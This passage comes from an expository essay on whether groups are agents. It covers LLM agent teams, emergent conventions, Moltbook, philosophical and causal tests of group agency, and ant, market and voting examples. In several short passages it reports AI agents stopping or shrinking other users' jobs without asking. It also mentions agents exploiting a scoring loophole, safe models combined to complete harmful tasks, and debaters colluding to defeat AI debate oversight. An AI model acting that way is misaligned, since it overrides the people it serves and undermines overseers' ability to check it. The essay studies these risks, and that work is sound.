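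Short records can produce apparent synergy by chance, so Riedl compared each group with shuffled versions of its own data. Some shuffles mixed up which agent had made which guess, which removes any lasting roles. Others shifted the agents' guesses in time relative to one another, which preserves each agent's habits but breaks any coordination between agents.

On the test of the whole group, only about 3.5% of groups were individually significant at the 5% level, fewer than expected by chance. Yet the pooled result for all 600 groups had a probability below 10⁻¹⁶ of arising by chance. If every group had scored higher than 80% of its shuffled versions, for example, none would be significant alone, but 600 such results would be almost impossible by luck. The pooled result is therefore evidence of a slight tendency across many groups, and it doesn't identify any particular group as integrated.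 Small flaws in the shuffled baseline could also distort it, because they would shift every group's score in the same direction. However, the test on pairs and several corrected versions of the analysis agreed with the pooled result.

Asking the agents to think about the others had a clearer effect. Data from three agents taken together then helped predict the whole group's next error, which it did not in the plain and persona conditions. Agents also settled into more distinct roles. But data from all three predicted the error no better than data from the best two of them. Riedl's explanation is that all the agents respond to the same feedback and none can observe another, so each adjusts to the group's total instead of to particular partners.

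The instruction did not significantly change how often groups found the number. Synergy predicted success only in combination with redundancy, meaning information that agents have in common. The instruction's estimated indirect effect on success, through increased synergy, narrowly missed significance. If a group becomes better coordinated but no better at reaching its goal, the coordination is weak evidence that the group is pursuing that goal.

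Results also varied with the model. Three other capable models did about as well as GPT-4.1 and succeeded more often with personas or the added instruction than without either. A small Llama model mostly kept overshooting in both directions. Agents based on Qwen3, a model that reasons at length before answering, sometimes got stuck reasoning about how to coordinate.

Riedl warns against taking synergy as a sign of sophisticated cognition or consciousness, because it is a relation between parts and a whole that also arises in simple systems. The two light switches, for example, have synergy. Synergy could be part of what makes a group an agent, but finding out whether a group acts for the sake of an outcome requires a causal test.

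### Agents with different owners

In the guessing game, every agent wanted the same total. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each served a different person and had to share something scarce. Its 77 scenarios covered a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, group orders and bookings, and a queue for software changes. It compared teams of these agents with a single coordinator that served everyone.

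In the computing scenarios, between 4 and 16 researchers each had an agent with jobs to run overnight. In one of them, the jobs needed 288 million tokens, the units in which language models process text, but the budget was 100 million. No agent was told to maximise the total value of the finished jobs, but each user had explained how much their own jobs mattered. The two Claude models achieved these shares of the best possible value:

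| | One coordinator | Separate agents that can message | Separate agents that can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 64% | 30% | 7% |
| Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% | 2% |

Larger teams left more of the work undone. Among Sonnet 5 agents, 66% took some action in teams of four, but only 10% did in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without asking about four to seven times per run. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than comparable runs without it, though individual users might resent it. In a market, a rising price would have pushed out the least valuable jobs, but these agents had no such signal and did not create one.

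Communication did not always help. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents were more successful at booking urgent patients when they could not message one another directly, perhaps because they could still read the shared patient notes. When the facts about a patient's urgency were spread over several calls, some agent had usually gathered them all by the end, even for patients that Opus 5 teams failed to book in time. In group orders, the agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the relevant request, but had the message in front of it only about half to two thirds of the time.

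Small rule changes fixed many of these failures. When agents had to read their messages before placing an order, 73% of previously failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 46% when the runs were simply repeated. Stricter booking instructions raised the clinic teams' success rate on Opus 5 from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. The poor results came from agents that waited, acted too soon or followed the wrong priorities, so they do not show that the group had a different goal.

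### Conventions and shared habits

Agents can also reach agreement without a shared task. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) paired agents at random and had each choose a letter from a list. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five rounds, and its instructions did not mention a wider population. With 24 agents and ten letters, the whole population settled on one letter by about round 15 in three of the four models tested. Populations of 200 also reached agreement.

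The local rule is easiest to see when agents choose between two letters, Q and M. An agent based on Llama 3.1 almost always kept its letter after a match and switched to its partner's after a mismatch. A letter that became slightly more common therefore produced more matches and spread further, much as a widely accepted good becomes money in Menger's account.

The letters were equally useful, yet some won far more often than others. With no memory, the agents had no significant preference between Q and M. By their third round, they chose M 56% of the time. The cause was an uneven response to mirror-image histories:

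| Remembered rounds, both mismatches | Next choice | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Played M, then Q | M | 84.8% |
| Played Q, then M | Q | 45.1% |

If the agents had treated the letters as interchangeable, the two probabilities would have been equal. Later rounds amplified the difference until M became dominant in the population.

Ashery and colleagues describe this as a collective bias that can emerge among individually unbiased agents. The agents are unbiased in their first moves, so a safety test of first moves alone would miss the bias. But each agent responds unevenly to past rounds, and researchers can measure this by giving one agent the right memories. The population's preference is weakly emergent because it follows from that response and many rounds of play.

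Conventions also differed in how easily a stubborn minority could overturn them. In one model, a single agent out of 48 (2% of the population) was enough. In another, it took 67%. An earlier experiment with people found a threshold of about 25%.

Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that such results could reflect data leakage, meaning that the models had already learned from their training text how these games turn out. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) accepts that contamination is an important problem but denies that it explains the main findings. Training on text about naming games could explain why agents converge at all, but it is a less natural explanation for why different models favour different letters.

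Copies of one model can also act alike without influencing one another. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) reports that agents given the same traffic warning kept avoiding the emptier road. Of 240 human participants, 129 had an average travel time under 60 minutes, but no agent did. People's tendencies varied, which may have spread them across both roads.

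*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) isolates this effect more directly. Groups of nine agents chose between services. The researchers gave all nine agents the same number in some groups and different numbers in others, but the full set of numbers across groups was the same in both conditions. In two models, agents chose each service at nearly the same overall rate either way, yet groups with different numbers wasted less capacity. An observer who saw nine agents make the same wasteful choice might suspect a plan, when the agents were only responding in the same way to the same input.

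### What happened on Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents only, opened in January 2026. Agents there seemed to debate their own consciousness, start a religion called Crustafarianism and write manifestos against humanity. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) argues that people were behind most of these episodes. The site claimed 1.5 million agents, but security researchers at Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts operated them. The news site 404 Media found that people could post as any agent.

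Li also looked at when agents posted. The software that ran them activated them at regular intervals, so irregular posting might mean that a person had stepped in. Li scored each agent by dividing the standard deviation of the time between its posts by the average time. An agent that posts every four hours, give or take an hour, scores 0.25. Li classed agents that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as influenced by people. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were in the autonomous group and 54.8% in the human-influenced one.

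None of the six viral themes Li traced began with an agent classed as autonomous. Claims of consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency promotion all began with accounts that posted irregularly. The affectionate phrase "my human" came from the site's instructions to agents. The origins of the manifestos and of a supposed secret language were less clear.

The percentages are rough. Li's labels were unrelated to what agents wrote or who owned them, so the main check was a 44-hour shutdown of the site. Li reports in one place that human-influenced agents returned first after the shutdown, and in another that autonomous agents did. A stronger reason for doubt is that anyone could post as an agent, which makes a striking post poor evidence of what agents do by themselves.

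More ordinary behaviour often followed the site's instructions. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, analysed 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments. By default, agents fetched a checklist from the site every 30 minutes and worked through it. When the site changed its posting limits, the agents' behaviour changed at once. Advice such as upvoting good posts had little effect until the site made it a step in the checklist. More than 91% of authors never returned to their own threads, and 3.3% of interactions were mutual, compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms.

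Other researchers found more social behaviour. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) reports that agents show many of the statistical regularities of human online communities. *MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month, reports that agents posted more after receiving many upvotes and objected when others broke a community's norms. It also reports that hostile early posts led to more conflict in the replies. If agents wrote these posts themselves, they were influencing one another. But a model trained on human forums might just reproduce the way people respond to votes and hostility, and none of these responses requires a common aim. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) leaves open whether the site is a thin imitation of human conversation or a different form of social behaviour.

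### The concern about collective goals

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists "emergent agency" among seven factors that could make groups of AI systems dangerous. The term refers to harmless systems combining into a group with goals or abilities that no member has. Developers mostly test models one at a time, so they might not notice this happening.

The case for collective abilities is already strong. OpenAI used a large number of agents working together to obtain its 2026 result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Srinivasan and colleagues cite an experiment in which attackers combined models that were each safe alone to complete harmful tasks that neither model could do reliably by itself. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, lists large collectives of agents as one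 of four possible routes to superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than large human organisations. People supplied the goal in the first two cases. A superintelligent collective could likewise pursue exactly what its operators asked for, and it would still be dangerous if they asked for something harmful.

In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) count a system as an agent, to some degree, if it acts towards an objective, represents how its actions lead to outcomes and adapts when that relationship changes. They argue that a group of language models with tools could do this better than its members can. Their definition does not specify where the objective comes from, so a group could qualify without having developed any goal of its own. They propose mechanisms that might produce such agency but do not measure it in a working group.

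In *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark*, La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers often claim emergence too easily. In many supposed multi-agent systems, a fixed program passes text from one model to the next, so the models neither act independently nor choose when to interact. Among more than 1,400 articles, La Malfa and colleagues found only 22 that dealt explicitly with agents acting at their own pace. Of the more than 60 papers they examined that mention emergent behaviour, only a few defined a way to measure it, and most described whatever had caught the researchers' attention.

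They acknowledge the reply that biologists also recognised the order in flocks and ant colonies by watching them. But watching alone did not reveal which rules the animals followed. The criticism is also less true of recent work. Srinivasan and colleagues ran agents that worked at the same time and responded to events as they arrived, and Riedl measured synergy against explicit baselines. Neither result shows that the agents had a new collective goal, so the more ambitious claims still need measurement.

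La Malfa and colleagues illustrate what such a claim would involve. Suppose agents are told to maximise productivity. If one of them finds a loophole in how its output is scored, the result is unexpected but still serves the original objective. It would be different if the group began to pursue another objective that nobody had given it. The learning price-setters do not seem to be an example of this. They kept prices high without being told to cooperate, but each was only trying to increase its own profit. Nobody had told the population that settled on M to prefer it either, but none of its agents was trying to make the others agree.

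## Tests for group agency, and how the cases compare

Local rules explain much of what these groups do, but a group whose members follow local rules could still be an agent. A brain also consists of cells that respond to their immediate surroundings. A neuron fires when the signals reaching it from other cells are strong enough. A person can be hungry or know the way home, though no single neuron can. If an explanation by local rules ruled out agency, people wouldn't be agents either.

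The discovery that ants clear beads near fresh scent marks therefore removes one reason to call a colony an agent, but it doesn't prove that the colony isn't one. Whether it is an agent depends on how its parts work together, and philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several tests for this.

### A ship, a map and a swarm of bees

The philosopher Jenann Ismael (2010), in *Self-Organization and Self-Governance*, imagines a ship on which nobody, not even the captain, has a plan of the whole vessel. Crew members follow simple scripts, such as taking a reading or passing on a number. But all the readings go onto one map, where the officers and their instruments plot the ship's position. They compare it with the destination, choose a course and send orders back to the crew. The next readings show the effects of those orders, and the cycle starts again.

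Ismael calls such a system self-governing. In a self-organising system, such as an ant colony, a school of fish or a free market, information about the whole also reaches the parts, but nothing first collects it and works out a plan. A scent trail reflects many ants' trips, yet it acts directly on each ant that meets it, in much the same way every time. On the ship, a report of a north wind can lead to different orders depending on the ship's position and destination. For Ismael, the advantage of self-governance is that the system can change its responses at once, without long conditioning.

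People are self-governing by this standard even if no part of the brain resembles a captain. The brain combines information from the senses and uses the result to direct the body, and the "map" can be spread over many cells. Ismael therefore disagrees with Dennett, who sees no sharp line between a termite colony and a person. In her view, talk of goals and decisions is literally true of a self-governing system because it describes the process that produces the behaviour.

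A honeybee swarm choosing a home is harder to classify. Its scouts' dances together form something like a map of the available sites. The resulting choice directs thousands of bees that have never seen the new home. The swarm pools more information than a flock needs to turn.

However, nothing in the swarm seems to take in all the sites at once. A scout follows one dance at a time, and preparations for departure depend on the number of scouts at a single site. That is why five good boxes side by side delayed the swarms' departure, whereas officers with five equally good harbours on their map could have picked one.

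So far, the swarm meets Ismael's requirement of pooling information better than her requirement of using it flexibly. Its response to a quorum varies with the weather, but the scouts' individual responses could explain that. Better evidence of flexibility would be a swarm that settled for a poorer site when its honey was running out, provided that hunger had not made each scout less choosy.

### Changing what an action leads to

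A definition based on experiments doesn't require finding a map inside the system. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A policy is the rule that determines what a system does in each situation. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe won't grow if someone widens the pipe. A firm that has set the most profitable price will change it if it learns that customers have become more sensitive to price.

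Their main example is a mouse on the middle one of three icy squares. It chooses left or right, but sometimes slips the other way. The cheese is usually on the right. An experimenter can change how often the mouse slips and where the cheese tends to be:

| Chance of moving the way it chooses | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Chance of cheese if it chooses left |
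|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 70% | 30% |
| 75% | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| 25% | 90% | 30% | 70% |
| 25% | 10% | 70% | 30% |

A clockwork mouse that always runs right does as well as a real one under the original conditions, but only the real mouse will learn to go left when that becomes the better choice. The real mouse needs time to discover the change, for example over repeated trials, so failing to adapt before it had a chance to notice would not count against it.

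This proviso affects how much the tuna oil experiment proves about ant colonies. The ants cleared a path although the oil gave them nothing solid to carry, so clearing had lost its usual benefit. In a stricter test, researchers would offer a colony oil day after day and see whether the ants stopped clearing. If they did, researchers would still have to find out whether the colony had adapted as a whole or each ant had learned separately.

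The result can also depend on whether the test includes the process that created the system. If someone replaces a heater with a cooler, the thermostat will keep switching it on in a cold room, so the thermostat on its own is not an agent. Its designers would have wired it differently had they known, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They treat learning programs the same way, because training would produce a different policy in a different world, but a program that has stopped learning generally keeps the policy it has. The pricing programs therefore pass while they are learning and fail once their tables are frozen. Even while learning, each program adapts to its own profit, so they count as two agents rather than one pair with a goal.

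For an insect colony, the creation process is natural selection. If clearing paths stopped being useful, selection might remove the habit over many generations, even if no individual colony ever changed its behavior. Including this process broadens the definition and risks crediting a colony with flexibility that only its lineage has.

Kenton and colleagues also provide a procedure that uses such experiments to work out which parts of a system are agents and what they want. They acknowledge that it merges agents that have the same goal. For example, if a person and a robot assistant both want what the person wants, the procedure treats them as a single agent. It therefore can't distinguish a group agent from several agents who happen to want the same thing.

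### When one actor can stand for many

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, deal with groups directly. They start with a detailed model of all the members and look for a simpler one in which a single actor stands for the group. Two translations connect the models. One, τ, converts detailed outcomes into simple ones, and the other, ω, converts a change to the detailed system into a change to the simple one. The simple model is valid if, for every change y that ω covers,

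τ(outcome of y in the detailed model) = outcome of ω(y) in the simple model

If chance is involved, the probabilities of the outcomes have to match. The group counts as a collective agent if the actor in a valid simple model responds rationally to some goal. Under this test, as under Dennett's intentional stance, agency is a matter of successful prediction, but here the predictions have to hold when someone intervenes.

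This test has been applied to the actor-critic, a common design for learning programs. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and tries to make its predictions accurate. The actor picks the action with the highest predicted reward. Neither part is trying to get the reward itself.

Suppose action A leads to a favourable state 20% of the time and action B 70% of the time. A reward follows in 90% of favourable states and 10% of others. An accurate critic predicts a reward rate of 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 for A and 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66 for B, so the actor picks B. If an experimenter swaps the two reward rates, the predictions become 0.74 for A and 0.34 for B, and the actor picks A. A single agent that wanted the reward would make the same choices. Jørgensen and colleagues proved that this match holds for any probabilities, at least for programs that make one decision.

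Kenton and colleagues had already suggested describing the program as one agent, but had not shown why this was valid. The one-agent description matters for safety because a standard analysis of the two parts finds no incentive for either to influence the state, although the program as a whole does pursue states that bring reward. However, the simple model leaves out the critic, so it covers changes to the actor and its surroundings but not to the critic. If someone corrupted the critic, the actor would follow its faulty feedback, and the program would no longer act as if it were pursuing reward.

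In the actor-critic, two parts with different aims behave as one agent. Conversely, two players with exactly the same aim may not. Suppose each player gets 2 points if both choose red, 1 point if both choose blue, and nothing if their choices differ. If both are choosing blue, neither gains by switching alone, so they may stay there. A single agent controlling both choices would always pick red, so modelling the players as one agent gives the wrong prediction. The prediction would be right if each player chose on the assumption that the other would adapt.

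### Why fixed policies are not enough

Anything counts as an agent if its supposed goal treats all outcomes as equally good, since whatever it does serves that goal perfectly. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its policy differs between at least two sets of circumstances. They proved that parts whose policies never change cannot together form a non-trivial agent. They assumed that every possible change in the simple model corresponds to a change in the detailed one, and that the simple model preserves differences in what the group responds to.

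The second condition is necessary because a fixed policy may include different responses to different situations. Suppose the members of a group always approach red light and avoid blue light, but a model of the group records only whether a light is on. When an experimenter switches from mostly red light to mostly blue, the group seems to have changed its policy towards light, although its members respond to each colour as they did before.

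Vicsek's particles, the random traders and the frozen pricing programs all have fixed policies. If the two conditions hold, no group of them is a non-trivial agent, however purposeful it looks. It is less clear whether real animals have fixed policies. For example, each returning harvester ant has more effect on departures when the air is humid, and a modeller could treat humidity either as changing the ants' policy or as another input to a fixed policy.

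Neurons pose the same problem. Their connections change with experience, so the result does not rule out agency in brains. But a modeller who counted a neuron's entire history as input could describe it as following one fixed rule for life. The proof is sound either way, but whether it applies depends on what the modeller counts as policy and what as input.

### Countries as agents in a voting simulation

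How a group makes decisions affects how well a one-agent model fits it. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country voted on how much to pollute, and each citizen's satisfaction was

aq − bq² − dQ²

Here q is pollution by the citizen's own country and Q is the world total. The citizen's benefit from the country's pollution depends on a, while b measures the harm from national pollution and d the harm from worldwide pollution. The researchers lowered a by different amounts for different citizens, as a tax or a campaign might, and worked out how the votes would change.

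The simple model replaced each country's citizens with one actor whose satisfaction had the same form, Aq − Bq² − DQ². Such an actor chooses

q = A/(2B) − (D/B)Q

It pollutes less if its own benefit falls or if other countries pollute more. A neural network learned from 1,000 examples how changes in citizens' preferences translate into changes in the countries' preferences, and the researchers tested the model on 500 new cases. They compared its errors with those of a baseline that always predicted the same pollution as before any change to the citizens' preferences:

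| Voting rule | Average error with countries as agents | Average error of the baseline | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, citizens report their preferences, payments give them a reason to be honest, and the country chooses the level with the highest total satisfaction. The good fit was guaranteed because adding up the citizens' formulas gives another formula of the same form, so taking 0.1 off one citizen's a takes exactly 0.1 off the country's A. The result for median voting is more informative because nothing guaranteed that a country would behave like one agent. Under the third rule, a randomly chosen citizen decides for everyone. Each chosen citizen acts rationally, but the country has no stable preferences that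 could be used to predict its choices.

The baseline was easy to beat because it ignored the changes. A more demanding comparison would be a similar neural network that predicted pollution directly, without assuming that countries want anything. If it did equally well, the low errors would be better evidence of what neural networks can do than of agency. Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept, and it shows that the same citizens can resemble a group agent under one voting rule and not under another.

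### Three judges who contradict themselves together

These countries had only one question to settle. Groups that have to answer several connected questions face a further difficulty, which List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, illustrate with an example from legal theory. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breaking a contract. They agree that the defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it. Grossi and Pigozzi (2012) set out their votes:

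| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each judge's views are consistent, the majority findings are not, because most judges find that there was a valid contract, most find that the defendant breached it, and most find that the defendant is not liable. Pettit (2003) describes two ways to decide such a case. If the court votes only on the conclusion, the defendant is not liable. If it votes on the two premises and draws the conclusion from the results, the defendant is liable, even though two of the three judges disagree.

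The gap can be even wider. Suppose a three-member committee will fund a project only if it is safe, legal and affordable. One member doubts that it is safe, another that it is legal and the third that it is affordable, but each accepts the other two points. Every condition gets two votes out of three. If the committee decides each condition separately by majority vote, it will fund a project that every member would reject.

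List and Pettit considered voting rules that accept any consistent set of opinions from each member, give all members equal weight, and settle each question in the same way, using only the members' opinions on that question. They proved that no such rule always gives a complete and consistent set of answers. A court that must give reasons for its verdicts, or a company that must stick to its plans, therefore sometimes has to adopt a judgement that most of its members reject. To predict that judgement, an observer needs to know the group's procedure as well as its members' opinions.

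In their later work, List and Pettit take this to support the view that some groups have minds of their own. Flanagan (2017), in *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?*, replies that the argument depends on an unstated premise about how members' attitudes determine a group's intention. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* reports that a first empirical test of the argument found no break between the attitudes of groups and those of their members. It concludes that the voting paradox is about how to design institutions, not what kinds of minds exist.

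The paradox shows that a group agent could not simply hold the majority view on everything. The critics are right that this does not prove that a group is an agent. The votes and the procedure together settle the verdict, and a simple machine could apply the procedure without being an agent. To be an agent, the court or committee would also have to act on its judgements and notice when they no longer fit the facts.

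### Agency relative to a frame

A change in what a model includes can change whether a thermostat passes or fails. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this is true of agency in general. They use a four-part definition in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to reach it. In their view, each part depends on a prior choice by the observer:

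- **Boundary:** When a person feels their way with a stick, the stick can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings.
- **Source of action:** Whether an action starts inside a system can depend on which causes the observer includes in the model.
- **Goal:** A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20° fits the goal of setting it to 20°, so the observer needs some further principle to decide which goals are meaningful.
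- **Adaptation:** One observer may call any change in output an adaptation, while another sees a fixed rule that always gives the same output for the same input.

Abel and colleagues offer a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof to future work. Their examples are convincing, but they don't make every answer equally good. Once an observer has chosen a frame, experiments can show whether the system adapts within it. Some frames also predict more than others, and Abel and colleagues suggest predictive power as one way to choose between them. A traffic jam's supposed desire to travel upstream is useless in any frame that includes the drivers' braking.

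Suppose an operator steps in whenever the work of a team of AI agents goes wrong. If the operator counts as part of the system, the system corrects itself; if only the software counts, someone outside the system fixes its failures. Anyone who claims that the team is an agent should therefore specify whether it includes the operator.

### Agents that have to keep themselves going

Enactivists, who base their account of mind on how living things maintain themselves, want to make agency less dependent on the observer. Stapleton and Froese (2015), in *Is Collective Agency a Coherent Idea?*, use three conditions from this tradition. An agent must set itself apart from its surroundings, shape its interaction with them more than they do, and act on goals that arise from its own needs. A bacterium maintains its own outer membrane and swims towards sugar because it will die without food. List and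 Pettit's robot fails the third condition, since its survival doesn't depend on whether the cylinders are upright.

A flock may meet the first two conditions but seems to fail the third. Stapleton and Froese argue that a flock exists exactly when the birds follow the flocking rules. It therefore can't be in poor condition and act to improve that condition, so it has no needs to act on. Their argument relies on Reynolds's three rules, and real flocks may be more varied.

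Insect colonies are their clearest example of a collective agent. A colony excludes outsiders by their smell, raises its own new members and keeps its food supplies and temperature within a tolerable range. They concede that a colony is less unified than an animal's body, since it moves only when its ants each walk to the new place, and they think agency comes in degrees. But regulation alone is weak evidence of agency, because individual insects following local rules might produce it without the colony having a goal of its own.

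Stapleton and Froese argue that teams of software agents fail at both levels, because people set the boundaries and goals of the members and the team. The two accept that artificial agents are possible in principle. Fourie (2026) reports in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* that the enactivists Barandiaran and Almendros applied the three conditions to current language models and concluded that the models are not agents.

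The enactive conditions and List and Pettit's favour different groups. A company or a well-organised AI team can meet List and Pettit's conditions with a written goal and a procedure for acting on it, while an insect colony has the needs that the enactive conditions require but no clear representation of a goal. The disagreement is partly about what "agent" should mean. For safety, the enactive conditions seem too strict, since a team could do serious harm pursuing a goal it doesn't need for its survival.

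### The eight cases side by side

The comparison below uses the features that mattered most in the individual cases. "Untested" marks a judgement based on theory, simulation or ordinary observation, without a direct experiment on the group.

| Case | Source of order | Shared interests | Group memory | Correction when blocked | Selection or design at group level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ants foraging and carrying loads | Contacts, scent marks and the pull of the load | Mostly shared within a colony (untested) | Scent trails and the load's direction | Carriers get round many obstacles, but ants in a mill keep circling | Selection on colonies is plausible (untested) |
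| Ants and bees choosing a nest | Recruitment and quorums | Strongly shared for this choice (untested) | Supporters at each site | Some split colonies reunite, and swarms return to a missing queen | Selection on colonies is most plausible here (untested) |
| Flocks, herds and locust swarms | Responses to neighbours | Partly shared, but each animal protects itself | Current direction of movement | Unknown for the group's course (untested) | Probably only selection on individuals (untested) |
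| Human crowds | Avoidance, contact and copying | From none in a crush to strong in a rescue | Earlier choices, in a cascade | People with a common aim adapt (untested), but lanes in a mixed crowd do not re-form | None unless members organise |
| Markets | Offers and prices | Mostly opposed, though trade benefits both sides | Prices and contracts | Traders get round price caps, but towards no common target (untested) | People design the trading rules but not the outcome |
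| Pricing algorithms | Learning from profits | High prices suit all sellers, but undercutting can pay | Learned tables and recent prices | High prices return after a forced cut, but frozen programs would ignore a rise in costs (untested) | Firms design each program but not the pair |
| Ecosystems and the Earth | Growth, competition and feedback | Mostly opposed, with some mutual benefit | Relationships between species (untested) | Some forests regrow, while others stay heath or grassland | Experimenters can select small communities, with mixed results |
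| Groups of AI agents | Instructions, messages and similar training | Shared in teams, often divided between owners | Files and message logs | Unreliable, but better with a safety lead | Operators design teams but not open networks |

Nearly all of these groups have some kind of memory, so having one does little to distinguish agents from the rest. Scent trails, prices and pricing tables all preserve effects of the past, but they don't specify how things should be. A file in an AI team can specify this, but the sepsis task showed that a member still has to check the work against it.

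Shared interests are also a poor guide to whether a group is an agent. The actor and the critic have different objectives but still behave like one agent, while the two players with identical payoffs may not. An insect colony's shared interests don't show that it can find a new way to its goal when its usual rules fail.

Whether a group corrects its course when blocked is a more informative test. Markets, pricing programs and forests recover from some disturbances, but the behaviour of individual traders, programs and plants can explain this without assuming that the whole has a goal. Among the animal groups, nest-choosing ant colonies do best. The main evidence is the two reunions of split colonies, though ants that kept recruiting to the fuller nest might have produced them. Experimenters could split colonies on purpose and remove the ants that normally lead others between nests. If a colony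 still reunited by some other means, and no single ant's rule explained the switch, it would be a much stronger candidate for group agency.

Groups of AI agents are the easiest to test, because researchers can copy them, change one thing and run them again. *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* (2026) argues that only causal methods can identify what drives unintended behaviour in such groups. It also warns that each agent's actions affect the others, which violates the usual assumption that treating one subject doesn't affect the rest. Experimenters may therefore need to compare whole groups rather than individual members.

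In one such experiment, researchers could change which results count as success, or remove the agent in charge, and give the team time to notice. They would then compare two predictions of what the team does next, one from a model that treats it as a single goal-directed actor and one from a model of the separate agents and their instructions. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest a related use in AI debate, a safety method in which two models argue against each other to help a judge find the truth. The method fails if the debaters collude, so it would help to show that they can't form a collective agent.
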